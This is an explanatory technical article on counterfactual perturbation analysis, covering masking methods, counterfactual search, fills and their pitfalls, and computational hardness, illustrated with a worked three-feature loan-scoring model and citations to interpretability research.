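# Counterfactual perturbation analysis for validating, debugging and explaining AI models

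## What is counterfactual perturbation analysis?

Counterfactual perturbation analysis is a method of studying an AI model by altering part of an input, running the model again and recording whether the output changes. In its basic form the method requires no access to the model's internals, so it can be applied to a credit-scoring formula, an image classifier, a language model or an agent built on one. The result can be a mask, which marks the parts of the input that mattered to the output, or a perturbed instance, which shows a complete altered input and the resulting output. Developers use both to check models and find faults in them. An institution that uses a model to help make decisions can also use them to explain a decision to the person it affects.

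### A loan model and its decision boundary

A model, for these purposes, is a function. It takes an instance, meaning one input such as a loan application, a photograph or a prompt, and returns an output. Suppose a bank scores loan applications on three features: yearly income in thousands, debt ratio in percent, and number of missed payments. The formula is

score = 0.08 × income − 0.06 × debt ratio − 0.5 × missed payments − 2

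and the bank approves the loan when the score is zero or above. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 30 and one missed payment scores 3.2 − 1.8 − 0.5 − 2 = −1.1, so the bank refuses.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. Here it consists of the applications that score exactly zero, which form a flat plane in the space of the three features. For an applicant with one missed payment, the boundary lies at an income of 31.25 + 0.75 × debt ratio; with no missed payments, it lies at 25 + 0.75 × debt ratio. One missed payment therefore offsets 6,250 of income, and one point of debt ratio offsets 750. A developer hardly needs perturbations for a formula this short, because the weights can be read directly. For a neural network with millions of weights, perturbing the inputs may be the only practical way to find the boundary near a given case. The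 short formula does let a reader check every result by hand. It also returns the same score every time, so one run per input is enough, whereas a language model that samples its answers may need many.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an instance, made to see how the output responds. The altered input is called a perturbed instance, whether or not the output changes. For example, raising the applicant's income to 45 gives a perturbed instance with a score of −0.7, which is still a refusal. A counterfactual is a perturbed instance, usually close to the original, for which the model gives a different output. The correct answer may stay the same. *iFlip* (2026), a paper on generating counterfactual texts, tells its human raters that the change refers to the label the model predicts, not the true label. The raters needed this instruction because the paper's simple example, which turns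 "The movie was boring" into "The movie was great", changes both the true sentiment and the predicted one.

### Two views of one refusal

A mask divides the features into those that keep their values and those that the analyst removes or replaces. The loan formula cannot run with a number missing, so the analyst removes a feature by resetting it to a reference value. The reference here is an applicant with an income of 50, a debt ratio of 22 and no missed payments, whom the bank would approve with a score of 0.68. Each of the three features can be kept or reset, so there are eight possible masks.

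| Features reset | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.10 | Refused |
| Income | −0.30 | Refused |
| Debt ratio | −0.62 | Refused |
| Missed payments | −0.60 | Refused |
| Income and debt ratio | 0.18 | Approved |
| Income and missed payments | 0.20 | Approved |
| Debt ratio and missed payments | −0.12 | Refused |
| All three | 0.68 | Approved |

Resetting any single feature leaves the refusal in place. Resetting income together with either debt ratio or missed payments reverses it. Resetting debt ratio and missed payments without income does not, so the income of 40 is enough by itself to keep the refusal in place. An analyst who tested one feature at a time and looked only at the decision would see three refusals and might conclude that none of the features mattered. Testing every combination avoids that error, but the number of combinations doubles with each added feature and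 exceeds a million at twenty features.

In the instance view, the analyst can choose any values and looks for a nearby application that the bank would approve. Raising income to 53.75 is enough to flip the decision, and so is removing the missed payment and raising income to 47.5. Lowering the debt ratio to 11.6 would also be enough, though that is a long way from the current 30. Removing the missed payment alone is not enough, because it adds only half a point to a score that is 1.1 points short.

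Changing income alone flips the decision in one view but not in the other because the reset stops at 50, short of this applicant's boundary at 53.75. If the analyst had picked 55 as the reference income, resetting income alone would have flipped the decision. A mask always depends on the reference values the analyst chose, so reporting it without them is incomplete.

### Origins

The idea of explaining by contrast is older than machine learning. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people usually ask why an event happened instead of something else they had in mind, and rarely just why it happened. He calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. For the loan applicant, the fact is the refusal and the foil is an approval. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in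 1990 that the contrast makes the question easier to answer. As *Explainable AI* (2017) summarises his point, the answer needs to give only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event.

Masking methods go back to occlusion tests on images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), researchers slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. On a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the most probable label was "pomeranian" for most positions but became "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face. Two papers from 2017 shaped the current field. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi) replaced the sliding square with a learned mask, and *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell) proposed counterfactuals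 as explanations for people subject to automated decisions. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) then showed that 26 existing explanation methods all simulate the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure and how they summarise the result. The paper traces their shared principle to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all respects but one.

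### Validation, debugging and explaining a decision

The same reruns can serve different purposes. Validation checks whether the model behaves as expected. Debugging looks for what produced an output known or suspected to be wrong. Explaining a decision starts from the question of the person it affects. Microsoft's tool documentation, *Counterfactuals analysis and what-if*, lists uses that match these purposes: changing sensitive attributes such as gender or ethnicity to see whether predictions change, debugging specific inputs in depth, and showing users what they could do to get a better outcome.

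A developer might start validating the loan model from the bank's credit policy. If a single missed payment is minor under the policy, the developer can set that feature to zero in a thousand refused applications and count how many decisions flip. The masks then show how often the missed payment decided a case, alone or together with other features. Counterfactuals also show how much income offsets one missed payment, which here is 6,250, and a credit officer can judge whether that is minor.

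A developer can also use the analysis to debug a decision. Suppose the bank discovers that the missed payment on this applicant's file belongs to somebody else. The table gives a score of −0.60 with the missed payment reset to zero, so the corrected file still fails and the false entry was not enough on its own to cause the refusal. The developer can check income next, since every mask that flips the decision includes it. If the recorded income was also out of date and the true income was at least 47.5, the threshold given by the instance view, then the two errors together caused the refusal.

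The applicant also learns different things from the mask and the counterfactual. The mask shows that, compared with the reference profile, her income counted against her in combination with either her debts or her missed payment. This might help her spot a wrong entry in her file, but it doesn't give her a target. The counterfactual gives her a target of 53,750, or 47,500 for a file without the missed payment, and she can see which is within reach. However, it is also much easier than the mask to misread as a promise.

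Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, distinguish explanations for developers from explanations for customers and patients. Developers use explanations mostly during training, and these should be faithful to the model and the data, even if that makes them complicated. Customers and patients receive explanations once the model is in use, and these should be easy to understand. Biecek and Samek acknowledge that many applications mix the two, but argue that research has concentrated on the lay audience and neglected developers. They also object to treating user studies as the final test of every method, since customers never see tools that only developers use. Likewise, evidence that a method helps engineers find faults does not show that it helps applicants, so each use needs its own evidence.

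Explaining a decision is also different from justifying it, and *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) uses this distinction to criticize methods designed to look convincing. The figure of 53.75 explains the refusal by showing what the refusal depended on, but rerunning the model cannot show whether a bank should refuse people with an income of 40, one missed payment and a debt ratio of 30.

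### Facts about the model and facts about the world

A perturbation is a controlled experiment on the model. The analyst changes an applicant's income and holds everything else fixed, so any change in the score must come from the income. Few experiments on people can isolate a cause this well, because nobody can live through the same year twice with different incomes. However, the finding applies only to the model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a long critique of the field, that such methods explain "the model, not the world".

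The loan example looks like an exception because the bank decides by the formula, so the statement that an income of 53.75 would have brought approval is true of the bank as well as of the formula. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) addresses this objection, arguing that the formula still leaves out two kinds of real-world relationship. One is the relationship between the features and repayment. In the paper's example, a bank's model takes the number of pets as an input, and a rejected applicant learns that she would have got the loan with two pets and a salary £5,000 higher. She could get pets without becoming any more likely to repay the loan.

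The other is how the features relate to each other. The counterfactual raises income but leaves the debt ratio at 30, which is unrealistic. If the ratio is yearly debt payments as a share of income, this applicant pays 12,000 a year, and earning more lowers her ratio even if her payments stay the same. At an income of about 49,500, the ratio would be a little over 24 percent and the score would already be above zero. The figure of 53,750 is therefore correct for the model if the ratio stays fixed, but about 4,000 too high as advice to the applicant.

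The word "counterfactual" causes some confusion because it has a stricter sense in the study of causes. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* borrows an example from that literature, which asks whether Mary would have woken with a headache had she taken an aspirin. Answering this requires a causal model of Mary, including the unobserved conditions of that particular night. A counterfactual for the loan formula only requires running the formula once more. It therefore takes little computation, but for the same reason it can't show what would happen to a person who tried to bring it about.

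People add their own assumptions to a counterfactual. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe an invented 32-year-old applicant who learns that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good, and that being two years older and perhaps better paid will do no harm. The corresponding assumption is safe for the three-feature formula above, because more income can only raise the score. Günther and colleagues show that both assumptions can fail for a formally correct counterfactual on the irregular boundary of a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. The applicant cannot tell which kind of model the bank uses.

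Developers and domain experts can make the same mistake with masks. Afroogh and colleagues discuss a study of a language model that assigned scanning protocols in neuroradiology. Removing the words that an attribution method had highlighted made the model perform substantially worse, so the model did depend on them. But expert reviewers found that the highlighted words often missed the clinically decisive concepts and gave weight to generic or spurious terms. A radiologist who read the highlights as medical reasons would have been misled. A developer would need to investigate the mismatch further, because the model may be relying on the wrong words, or the highlighting may have missed other words that it also relies on. Afroogh and colleagues object to calling such results explanations, but they accept that the tools are useful for debugging. In both validation and debugging, perturbations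 show what the model responds to, but someone who knows the subject has to judge what it should respond to.

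## How is a mask computed, and what does it show?

The loan application had only eight possible masks, but a 224-by-224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, too many to test every combination. Practical methods therefore test only some of the masks, and they differ mainly in how they choose them.

### Sliding a patch across the image

Occlusion, the oldest of these methods, tests one region at a time. The analyst covers a square R, reruns the model and records how far the score for the class of interest falls:

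importance of R = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

Here x is the image and f is the model's score for that class. A positive value means the region supported the class, and a negative value means the region counted against it. Repeating this across the image gives a heatmap. With a 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time, a 224-pixel photograph takes 13 × 13 = 169 model runs. The method needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input value.

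The analyst still has to choose the patch. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) varied the patch's size, shape and replacement pixel values for a model that detects floods in satellite radar images. Different settings gave ambiguous and sometimes contradictory maps for the same prediction. Testing one patch at a time also has the same weakness as resetting one loan feature at a time. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering either one leaves the other in view, so the score for "dog" may hardly move.

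### Learning the mask

Fong and Vedaldi replaced the fixed patch with an optimiser that searches for the region. Their mask m gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it completely and values in between mix the two. To find what the model needs, the optimiser minimises

f(masked image) + λ₁ × Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ × roughness of m

The first term is the class score after masking, which is low when the mask removes the evidence that the score depends on. The second is a size penalty; without it, the optimiser could remove the whole image. The third is a smoothness penalty on sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. The two λ values set the weight of each penalty.

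The smoothness penalty is there because an unconstrained optimiser tends to find patterns that fool the network. One early mask put swirls around the rim of a cup, and another added sharp artifacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole as intended. Fong and Vedaldi also used a coarse 28 × 28 mask and shifted the image randomly by a few pixels, so that the result could not depend on one exact pattern.

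The optimiser improves the mask by gradient descent, over 300 steps in the published experiments, so the analyst needs access to the model's gradients. The result is a claim that anyone can test by editing the image. For example, another method had highlighted the rear bumper of a truck, but blurring the bumper raised the "truck" score from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was not supporting that label.

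The weights λ₁ and λ₂ caused a problem of their own. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, pointed out that score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so different weights give different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. Their extremal perturbations fix the area instead:

m_a = the smooth mask of area a with the highest f(image with only the masked-in region kept)

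a* = the smallest area a at which that score reaches a chosen level

The experiments tested regions covering 5 to 80 percent of the image, with everything outside the region blurred and the score threshold set to the score of the untouched image. This search also needs gradients.

Blurring all but about 15 percent of a porcupine photograph raised its score, possibly because the blur removed evidence for other classes. The optimiser had also selected the preserved region for its high score. The result shows that this region was enough for a high score, but not that the model ignores the rest when given the full photograph.

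### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoided both gradients and optimisation. Their method generates N random masks, runs the model on each masked image and computes for every pixel p

importance of p = Σ f(image under mask i) × mᵢ(p) / (N × average mask value)

Covert and colleagues show that, apart from the softened mask edges, this is the average score over the masks that keep the pixel. The loan model has only eight masks, so the averages are easy to calculate. The average score is −0.61 over the masks that keep income, −0.45 over those that keep the debt ratio and −0.46 over those that keep the missed payment. Income therefore counts most towards the refusal.

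RISE draws its masks on a coarse grid, then enlarges and shifts them, because switching pixels on and off independently would need far more samples and can make the scores erratic. In one test, a classifier reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map showed that the label came from the only black sheep. Later work extended the method to object detectors. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), the extended version scores both the label and the location of each detected object.

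### Deletion and preservation

An analyst can ask what must go for the output to be lost, or what is enough to keep it. The first is the deletion question and the second is the preservation question. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines the two kinds of answer for a set of features S and a small tolerance ε:

S is sufficient if |f(x) − f(only S kept)| ≤ ε

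S is necessary if |f(S removed) − f(everything removed)| ≤ ε

A sufficient set is not always necessary, because the features outside it may also be sufficient. In the loan example, judged by the decision instead of the score, the income of 40 is sufficient for the refusal but not necessary, because the debt ratio and the missed payment together would also lead to a refusal.

On photographs, the two answers can differ greatly in size. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, rank pixels by their estimated influence, then add them to a blank image in that order and remove them from the original in the same order. Their method needs no gradients and takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50, a common classifier. They prove that finding the smallest sets exactly is intractable in general, so the method approximates them.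 On average across three models and three datasets, about 4 percent of the image was enough to restore the original label, while a region that was both sufficient and necessary and also matched the original confidence covered about 53 percent.

A model can keep the same label even when its confidence falls very low. For one photograph of a washbasin, the model gave the right label with a confidence of 0.6, but its confidence was only 0.04 when it saw just the small sufficient region. Its confidence was 0.757 for a larger region that was both sufficient and necessary, and when that region was removed, it labelled the image a toilet seat. A developer who saw only the small region would have a poor idea of what produced the original confidence of 0.6.

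Showing the model more of the original image does not always help either. In another photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for the model to predict "ladybug", but adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a young newt. Fong and colleagues had found that, for 98.45 percent of images, the score rose steadily with the area shown until it matched the score for the full image. But they compared only the best smooth mask at each size, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens when someone adds arbitrary pixels.

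### What replaces the removed part

As with the loan formula, removing part of an image really means replacing it. The analyst's choice of fill decides what the rerun tests.

| Fill | What the rerun tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Whether the output depends on fine detail in the region | Broad shapes and colours remain |
| Mean or other constant value | Whether the output survives a uniform patch | The patch may look like an object, or may match what was already there |
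| Noise | Whether the output survives a patch with no structure | The model may recognise the noise as a texture or sound |
| Generated content | Whether the output survives a plausible alternative | The generator may restore what the mask removed |

Petsiuk and colleagues point out that the fill used for hidden pixels can create false evidence. If an analyst reveals an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, the classifier may label it a balloon, so the team revealed pixels on a blurred background. When deleting pixels, they used a constant fill instead, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

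Audio gives the clearest measurements of this effect. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, replaced all the sound in 1,100 clips and examined how three classifiers labelled them. None of the fills was neutral. One classifier labelled every clip filled with zeros "Silence". Its most common label was "Mains hum" when the fill was each frequency's average level, and "White noise" when the fill was random noise.

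They then partially masked the clips and tracked the scores of all 527 sound classes. Between 41 and 77 percent of their movement was at right angles to the straight line between the scores for the original clip and those for the fully filled one. If masking only weakened the original output, the scores would move along that line. Some of the movement at right angles may come from the remaining fragments of real sound, but its direction varied with the combination of model and fill. An occlusion map or a RISE map tracks only one class score, so it would not show this movement.

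The choice of fill also affects comparisons between methods. Researchers often test a heatmap by deleting its highest-ranked pixels first and measuring how fast the model's score drops. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran this test on more than 15 methods and found that the ranking of methods depended heavily on the fill. They proved that this can happen even with a linear model, where zero fill makes occlusion and RISE optimal and uniform noise favours two gradient methods. None of the existing fills they tested both removed the information and kept the image close to what the model normally sees. With most fills, the model confidently named a class even when the image contained only fill.

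*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) shows the same difficulty in a comparison of explanations for several models that inspect maps of silicon wafers. Switching from zeros to blur moved one model from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. Zero is a sensible default for these maps because it already represents the background, whereas one classifier treated it as a separate sound class in the audio clips.

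To avoid unnatural patches, analysts often fill the masked region with generated content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue to test whether a model would still report disease. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, warn that crude fills make unimportant regions look important, while generated fills can hide important ones. For example, a generator given most of a handwritten 8 may redraw the missing stroke, so the model's score doesn't change. Popescu and colleagues proposed fills that resemble the data but share as little as possible with the original, and tested them on handwritten digits.

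In the loan model, changing the reference income from 50 to 45 increases the number of features the mask needs from two to three, even though the applicant and the formula stay the same. No pair of resets now flips the decision, as the three pairs score −0.22, −0.20 and −0.12. Only resetting all three features brings approval, with a score of 0.28. An analyst should therefore repeat the analysis with at least one other reasonable fill.

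### Table columns and words

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three ways to fill a hidden column in a table. Suppose the analyst hides the debt ratio. A single reference sets it to one value, such as 22. A marginal replacement averages the model's output over debt ratios from the whole reference population. A conditional replacement averages only over people who share the applicant's other values, here an income of 40 and one missed payment. Marginal and conditional replacement agree in general only when the features are independent. Conditional replacement avoids impossible combinations, but the analyst has to estimate how the features depend on each other, and few past applicants may share all of the applicant's other values.

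In text, masking usually means replacing each masked word with a placeholder token, as *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) does and calls standard practice. Scoring words one at a time can mislead because words depend on each other. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". But "fails" is only positive because "never" comes before it, and masking "never" turns the model's prediction negative.

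Finding such interactions takes many runs. SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to learn interactions of up to five words in a 100-word input. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number about tenfold by fitting decision trees to the masked outputs. The trees exploit the fact that, in language models, a strong interaction among several words usually comes with strong interactions among some of the same words. Removing the features that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those chosen by a method that ignores interactions.

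A language model that writes free text has no class score to track, so the analyst must construct one. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the original response fixed and adds up the log-probability of its tokens, first with the original prompt and then with parts of the prompt masked:

change = log p(response | original prompt) − log p(response | masked prompt)

A positive value means that masking made the response less likely. Computing it requires access to the model's token probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that the probability of the original wording can drop sharply even when the model would give the same answer in different words after masking.

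The alternative is to sample new answers and count how many change. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the prompt was a puzzle about working time. Removing the request to convert units changed the answer in all five samples, and removing an instruction to report a smaller number changed none. Removing the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds changed only one, although no calculation was possible without them. The model fell back on small, generic numbers, which usually matched its original answer. A low count therefore does not prove that the model did not use the removed text.

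### What a mask cannot say

A heatmap ranks features but does not show which changes would alter the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, imagine a rejected borrower who learns that income and loan amount mattered most. She cannot tell whether changing one would be enough, whether she must change both, or whether even changing both would fail. Their method looks for sets of features where replacing the whole set flips the decision but replacing only part of it does not. This answers her question for the particular replacement used.

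A mask also does not show the direction of the change. If it marks income as important, the applicant cannot tell whether she needs more or less of it unless she sees the reference value. If the analyst averaged over many customers, some richer and some poorer than she is, there is no single direction. The mask does not give an amount either, such as the income of 53.75 that would get this applicant approved. To find that amount, the analyst has to search over feature values as well as over which features to replace.

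## How is a counterfactual found, and when is it a fair test of the model?

Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights until the outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues reversed this to find counterfactuals. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input x′ until the model returns a chosen target output y′. The quantity to minimise is

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the output is from the target, and the second measures how far the altered input is from the original x. The weight λ balances the two. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to the target.

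### Running the search on the loan example

For the loan, the target is a score of zero, the lowest that the bank approves. The missed payment is in the past, so it stays fixed and only income and debt ratio can move. These come in different units, so the distance divides each change by the feature's typical spread among applicants and adds up the results:

d = |change in income| / spread of income + |change in debt ratio| / spread of debt ratio

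Wachter and colleagues measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between applicants' values and the median value. Suppose this is 10 for income and 8 for the debt ratio. Raising income by 13.75 is then a move of 1.38 deviations, and lowering the debt ratio by 18.33 is a move of 2.29 deviations, so the search returns the income change.

When λ is below about 0.57, the penalty for any change outweighs the gain, so the application stays the same. At λ = 1 the best income is 45.9, which is still refused. It rises to 53.0 at λ = 10 and 53.7 at λ = 100. As λ grows, the score approaches zero from below without reaching it, so the analyst has to set a target score slightly above zero or check the final step by hand.

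Now suppose that applicants at this bank differ more in their debts, so the spread of the debt ratio is 15. The same reduction in debt becomes a move of only 1.22, so the search returns it instead of the income rise. The result changes because the other people in the bank's files are different, even though the applicant and the formula are the same.

The counterfactual also depends on how the distance combines the changes. If the analyst squares the scaled changes before adding them, with the original spreads of 10 and 8, the nearest counterfactual changes both features, giving an income of 50.1 and a debt ratio of 25.1. Adding absolute changes tends to produce sparse counterfactuals, which change few features. Sparsity is separate from proximity, which is how small the total change is. The median absolute deviation is zero for any feature on which more than half of the applicants share one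 value, as they might for missed payments, so the analyst has to set a spread for that feature by hand.

Wachter and colleagues saw the same effects in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they searched for changes to these inputs that would give an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search mostly changed the grade average, because its numerical range is much narrower than that of the exam scores. It raised one student's average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. When they instead divided each input's change by that input's spread and added up the absolute values, that student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

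The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the first searches produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran each search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the result nearer to the student's original data. For both black students in their sample, the resulting counterfactual changed race to white and raised the exam score, which shows that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the predictions are independent of race, because it gives only one set of changes that is enough to alter the prediction.

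### Asking for several counterfactuals

The nearest counterfactual may involve something the applicant cannot change, even though another route was open to her. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering several, and obtained them by starting the search from different random points. DiCE, a tool that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, puts variety into the objective itself. It looks for several counterfactuals c₁, c₂, … at once and minimises

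average output loss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

diversity = the determinant of K, where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − K₁₂², which is near 0 when they are almost identical and near 1 when they are far apart. In the loan example, where the spread is 10 for income and 8 for debt ratio, counterfactuals with incomes of 53.75 and 54.75 are 0.1 apart and have a diversity of 0.17. Replacing the second with one that keeps the original income but has a debt ratio of 11.67 raises the diversity to 0.95. With enough weight on diversity, the tool therefore returns one counterfactual that changes income and one that changes the debt ratio, even though the second is farther from the original input.

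DiCE also lets the analyst choose which features may vary and set a range for each. These limits can rule out every counterfactual. If this applicant can raise her income to at most 50 and cut her debt ratio to no less than 27, her best possible score is −0.12 and the bank still refuses her.

### How hard it is to find the nearest one

With only three features, anyone can confirm that no permitted combination of changes alters the model's output. But when a search on a large model finds no counterfactual, it may simply have missed one. Gradient searches can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Tree ensembles and other models without useful gradients need different methods, such as an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates, or a greedy search, which changes one feature at a time. None of these methods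 is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results on how long it takes to compute a guaranteed answer. For a linear classifier or a single decision tree, an algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The loan formula belongs to this group. For ensembles of trees and for neural networks built from the common ReLU unit, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

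Artelt and colleagues also proved that finding a counterfactual remains hard even when an approximate answer is acceptable. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter and colleagues' objective within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible one, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, averaged decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the model, so that a good enough counterfactual would solve the puzzle.

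These theorems cover only the worst case for features with two possible values. A model trained on ordinary data may be much easier to search than one designed to encode a puzzle. Artelt and colleagues leave general results for continuous features, such as income, as an open problem. They recommend accepting a reasonable counterfactual in many applications, and avoiding some model types where the law or the stakes require the best one.

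*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) shows that even when a classifier is a known Boolean formula, finding the counterfactual with the fewest changes, or the nearest one by a given distance, is NP-hard. Checking that a proposed input changes the class takes one evaluation, but confirming that no nearer one exists is intractable in general. A counterfactual found by heuristic search therefore gives only an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary, which may be closer in a direction the search missed.

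A counterfactual is also only guaranteed to hold while the other features keep their values. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, a classifier recommends an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it recommends the cinema. Changing the activity to skiing changes the recommendation to the mountain, but on a mild day the classifier recommends the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing. Likewise, an income of 53.75 is enough for this loan applicant, but someone with one missed payment and a debt ratio of 40 needs 61.25. Nearly all existing methods produce counterfactuals with this limitation. A stronger explanation would give new values that rule out the original class whatever the other features are, but Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always supply one.

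### When the search produces an adversarial example

On a photograph, the same objective can produce an image that looks identical to the original but gets an entirely different label. A photograph has tens of thousands of features, and a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the score. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example, and they studied how to make them before Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals as explanations. One method, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. As Wachter and colleagues point out, the result is also a counterfactual.

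The same search procedure may produce adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, but the altered images differ. An adversarial example usually lies slightly outside the range of real photographs, and it shows a person nothing new. A counterfactual that works as an explanation should be plausible, meaning that it resembles inputs that could occur in reality, and should differ from the original in a way a person can name. A smiling version of an unsmiling face meets both conditions. Wachter and colleagues thought that plausibility matters at least as much as closeness to the original, and that further research was needed before counterfactuals could reliably explain images.

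An adversarial example shows that the decision boundary runs very close to an ordinary input in a direction that people cannot see. An attacker could exploit this weakness, and the developer might respond by training on such examples. But an adversarial example shows little about which visible parts of the photograph the classifier normally relies on. A plausible counterfactual gives better evidence about that. If the label changes when a realistic edit alters only the background, the developer may have found a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

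A search that accepts only realistic images will miss many adversarial weaknesses, so a developer who cares about attacks needs an unrestricted search as well.

### Editing a photograph with a generative model

One way to keep the search among realistic images is to run it through a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, do this without any further training. To turn an unsmiling face into one that a classifier labels as smiling, their method takes these steps:

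1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 60 of a 200-step process, so that its broad content survives.
2. Give the classifier the current estimate of the clean image, which at the start is the photograph itself. Compute the gradient of a loss that rewards the "smile" label and penalises differences from the original, both in general appearance and pixel by pixel.
3. Mark the 5 percent of pixels with the largest classifier gradients as a wide mask, and the top half of those as a narrow mask. Enlarge both slightly to make them less scattered.
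4. Inside the wide mask, remove some noise while following the gradient towards "smile". Outside it, put back the original photograph with the matching amount of noise.
5. Estimate the clean image from the result in a single calculation. Keep this estimate inside the narrow mask and restore the original pixels everywhere else.
6. Return to step 2 with the new estimate and draw new masks, until no noise is left.

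If the label has not changed by the end, the method runs again with more weight on the classification part of the loss. It uses the narrow mask because, in early experiments with one mask for both purposes, the classifier's gradient shrank as the image approached the target label, and the penalties for differing from the original dominated.

On a standard set of celebrity faces, MaskDiME changed the predicted label for every image, for smiling and for age. It also changed every label on street scenes, where the classifier chose between driving forward and slowing down and the edits included changing the colour of traffic lights. It ran more than 30 times faster than DiME, the method it builds on.

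However, the share of changed labels is a weak measure of quality. On the smiling task, Guo and colleagues also tested a version of their method without masks, which also changed every label but left visible artefacts. It scored 15.94, against 0.71 for the full method, on a common measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better. But this measure favours small edits, since an image that is mostly unchanged will look realistic on average. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has a set of correct counterfactuals to compare with.

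Using gradients also limits what a developer can find. The method edits the places where the classifier is most sensitive at that moment, so it may never try a change elsewhere that would also alter the label. On datasets with many classes, noisy gradients can put the mask in the wrong place.

### When features depend on each other

Even with its masks, MaskDiME's smile edits changed an average of 2.78 facial attributes per image. Some of these changes are hard to avoid, because a smile affects several parts of a face together. The usual search on tabular data has the opposite problem, since it can change one column without changing related ones.

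Suppose the bank's files also recorded monthly income, and training had split the weight between the two columns:

score = 0.04 × yearly income + 0.48 × monthly income − 0.06 × debt ratio − 0.5 × missed payments − 2

Monthly income is a twelfth of yearly income, so this formula gives every real applicant the same score as the old one, but its counterfactuals differ. If only yearly income changes, it must now reach 67.5 instead of 53.75, while monthly income still corresponds to 40 a year. No real applicant could have both values. The nearest counterfactual also switches from income to debt. With spreads of 10 for yearly income and 8 for the debt ratio, a change in either income column, or in both together, now has a distance of 2.75, while the debt change is still 2.29. A developer who compared the two models by their counterfactuals might conclude that the second relies less on income, even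 though both give every real applicant the same score.

If her debt payments stay the same, her debt ratio also falls as her income rises, so the figure of 53,750 is too high as advice. Holding the ratio fixed shows how the model uses the income column, while letting it fall shows what a pay rise would do to her score. Both tests are legitimate, so an analyst needs to report which features were allowed to change.

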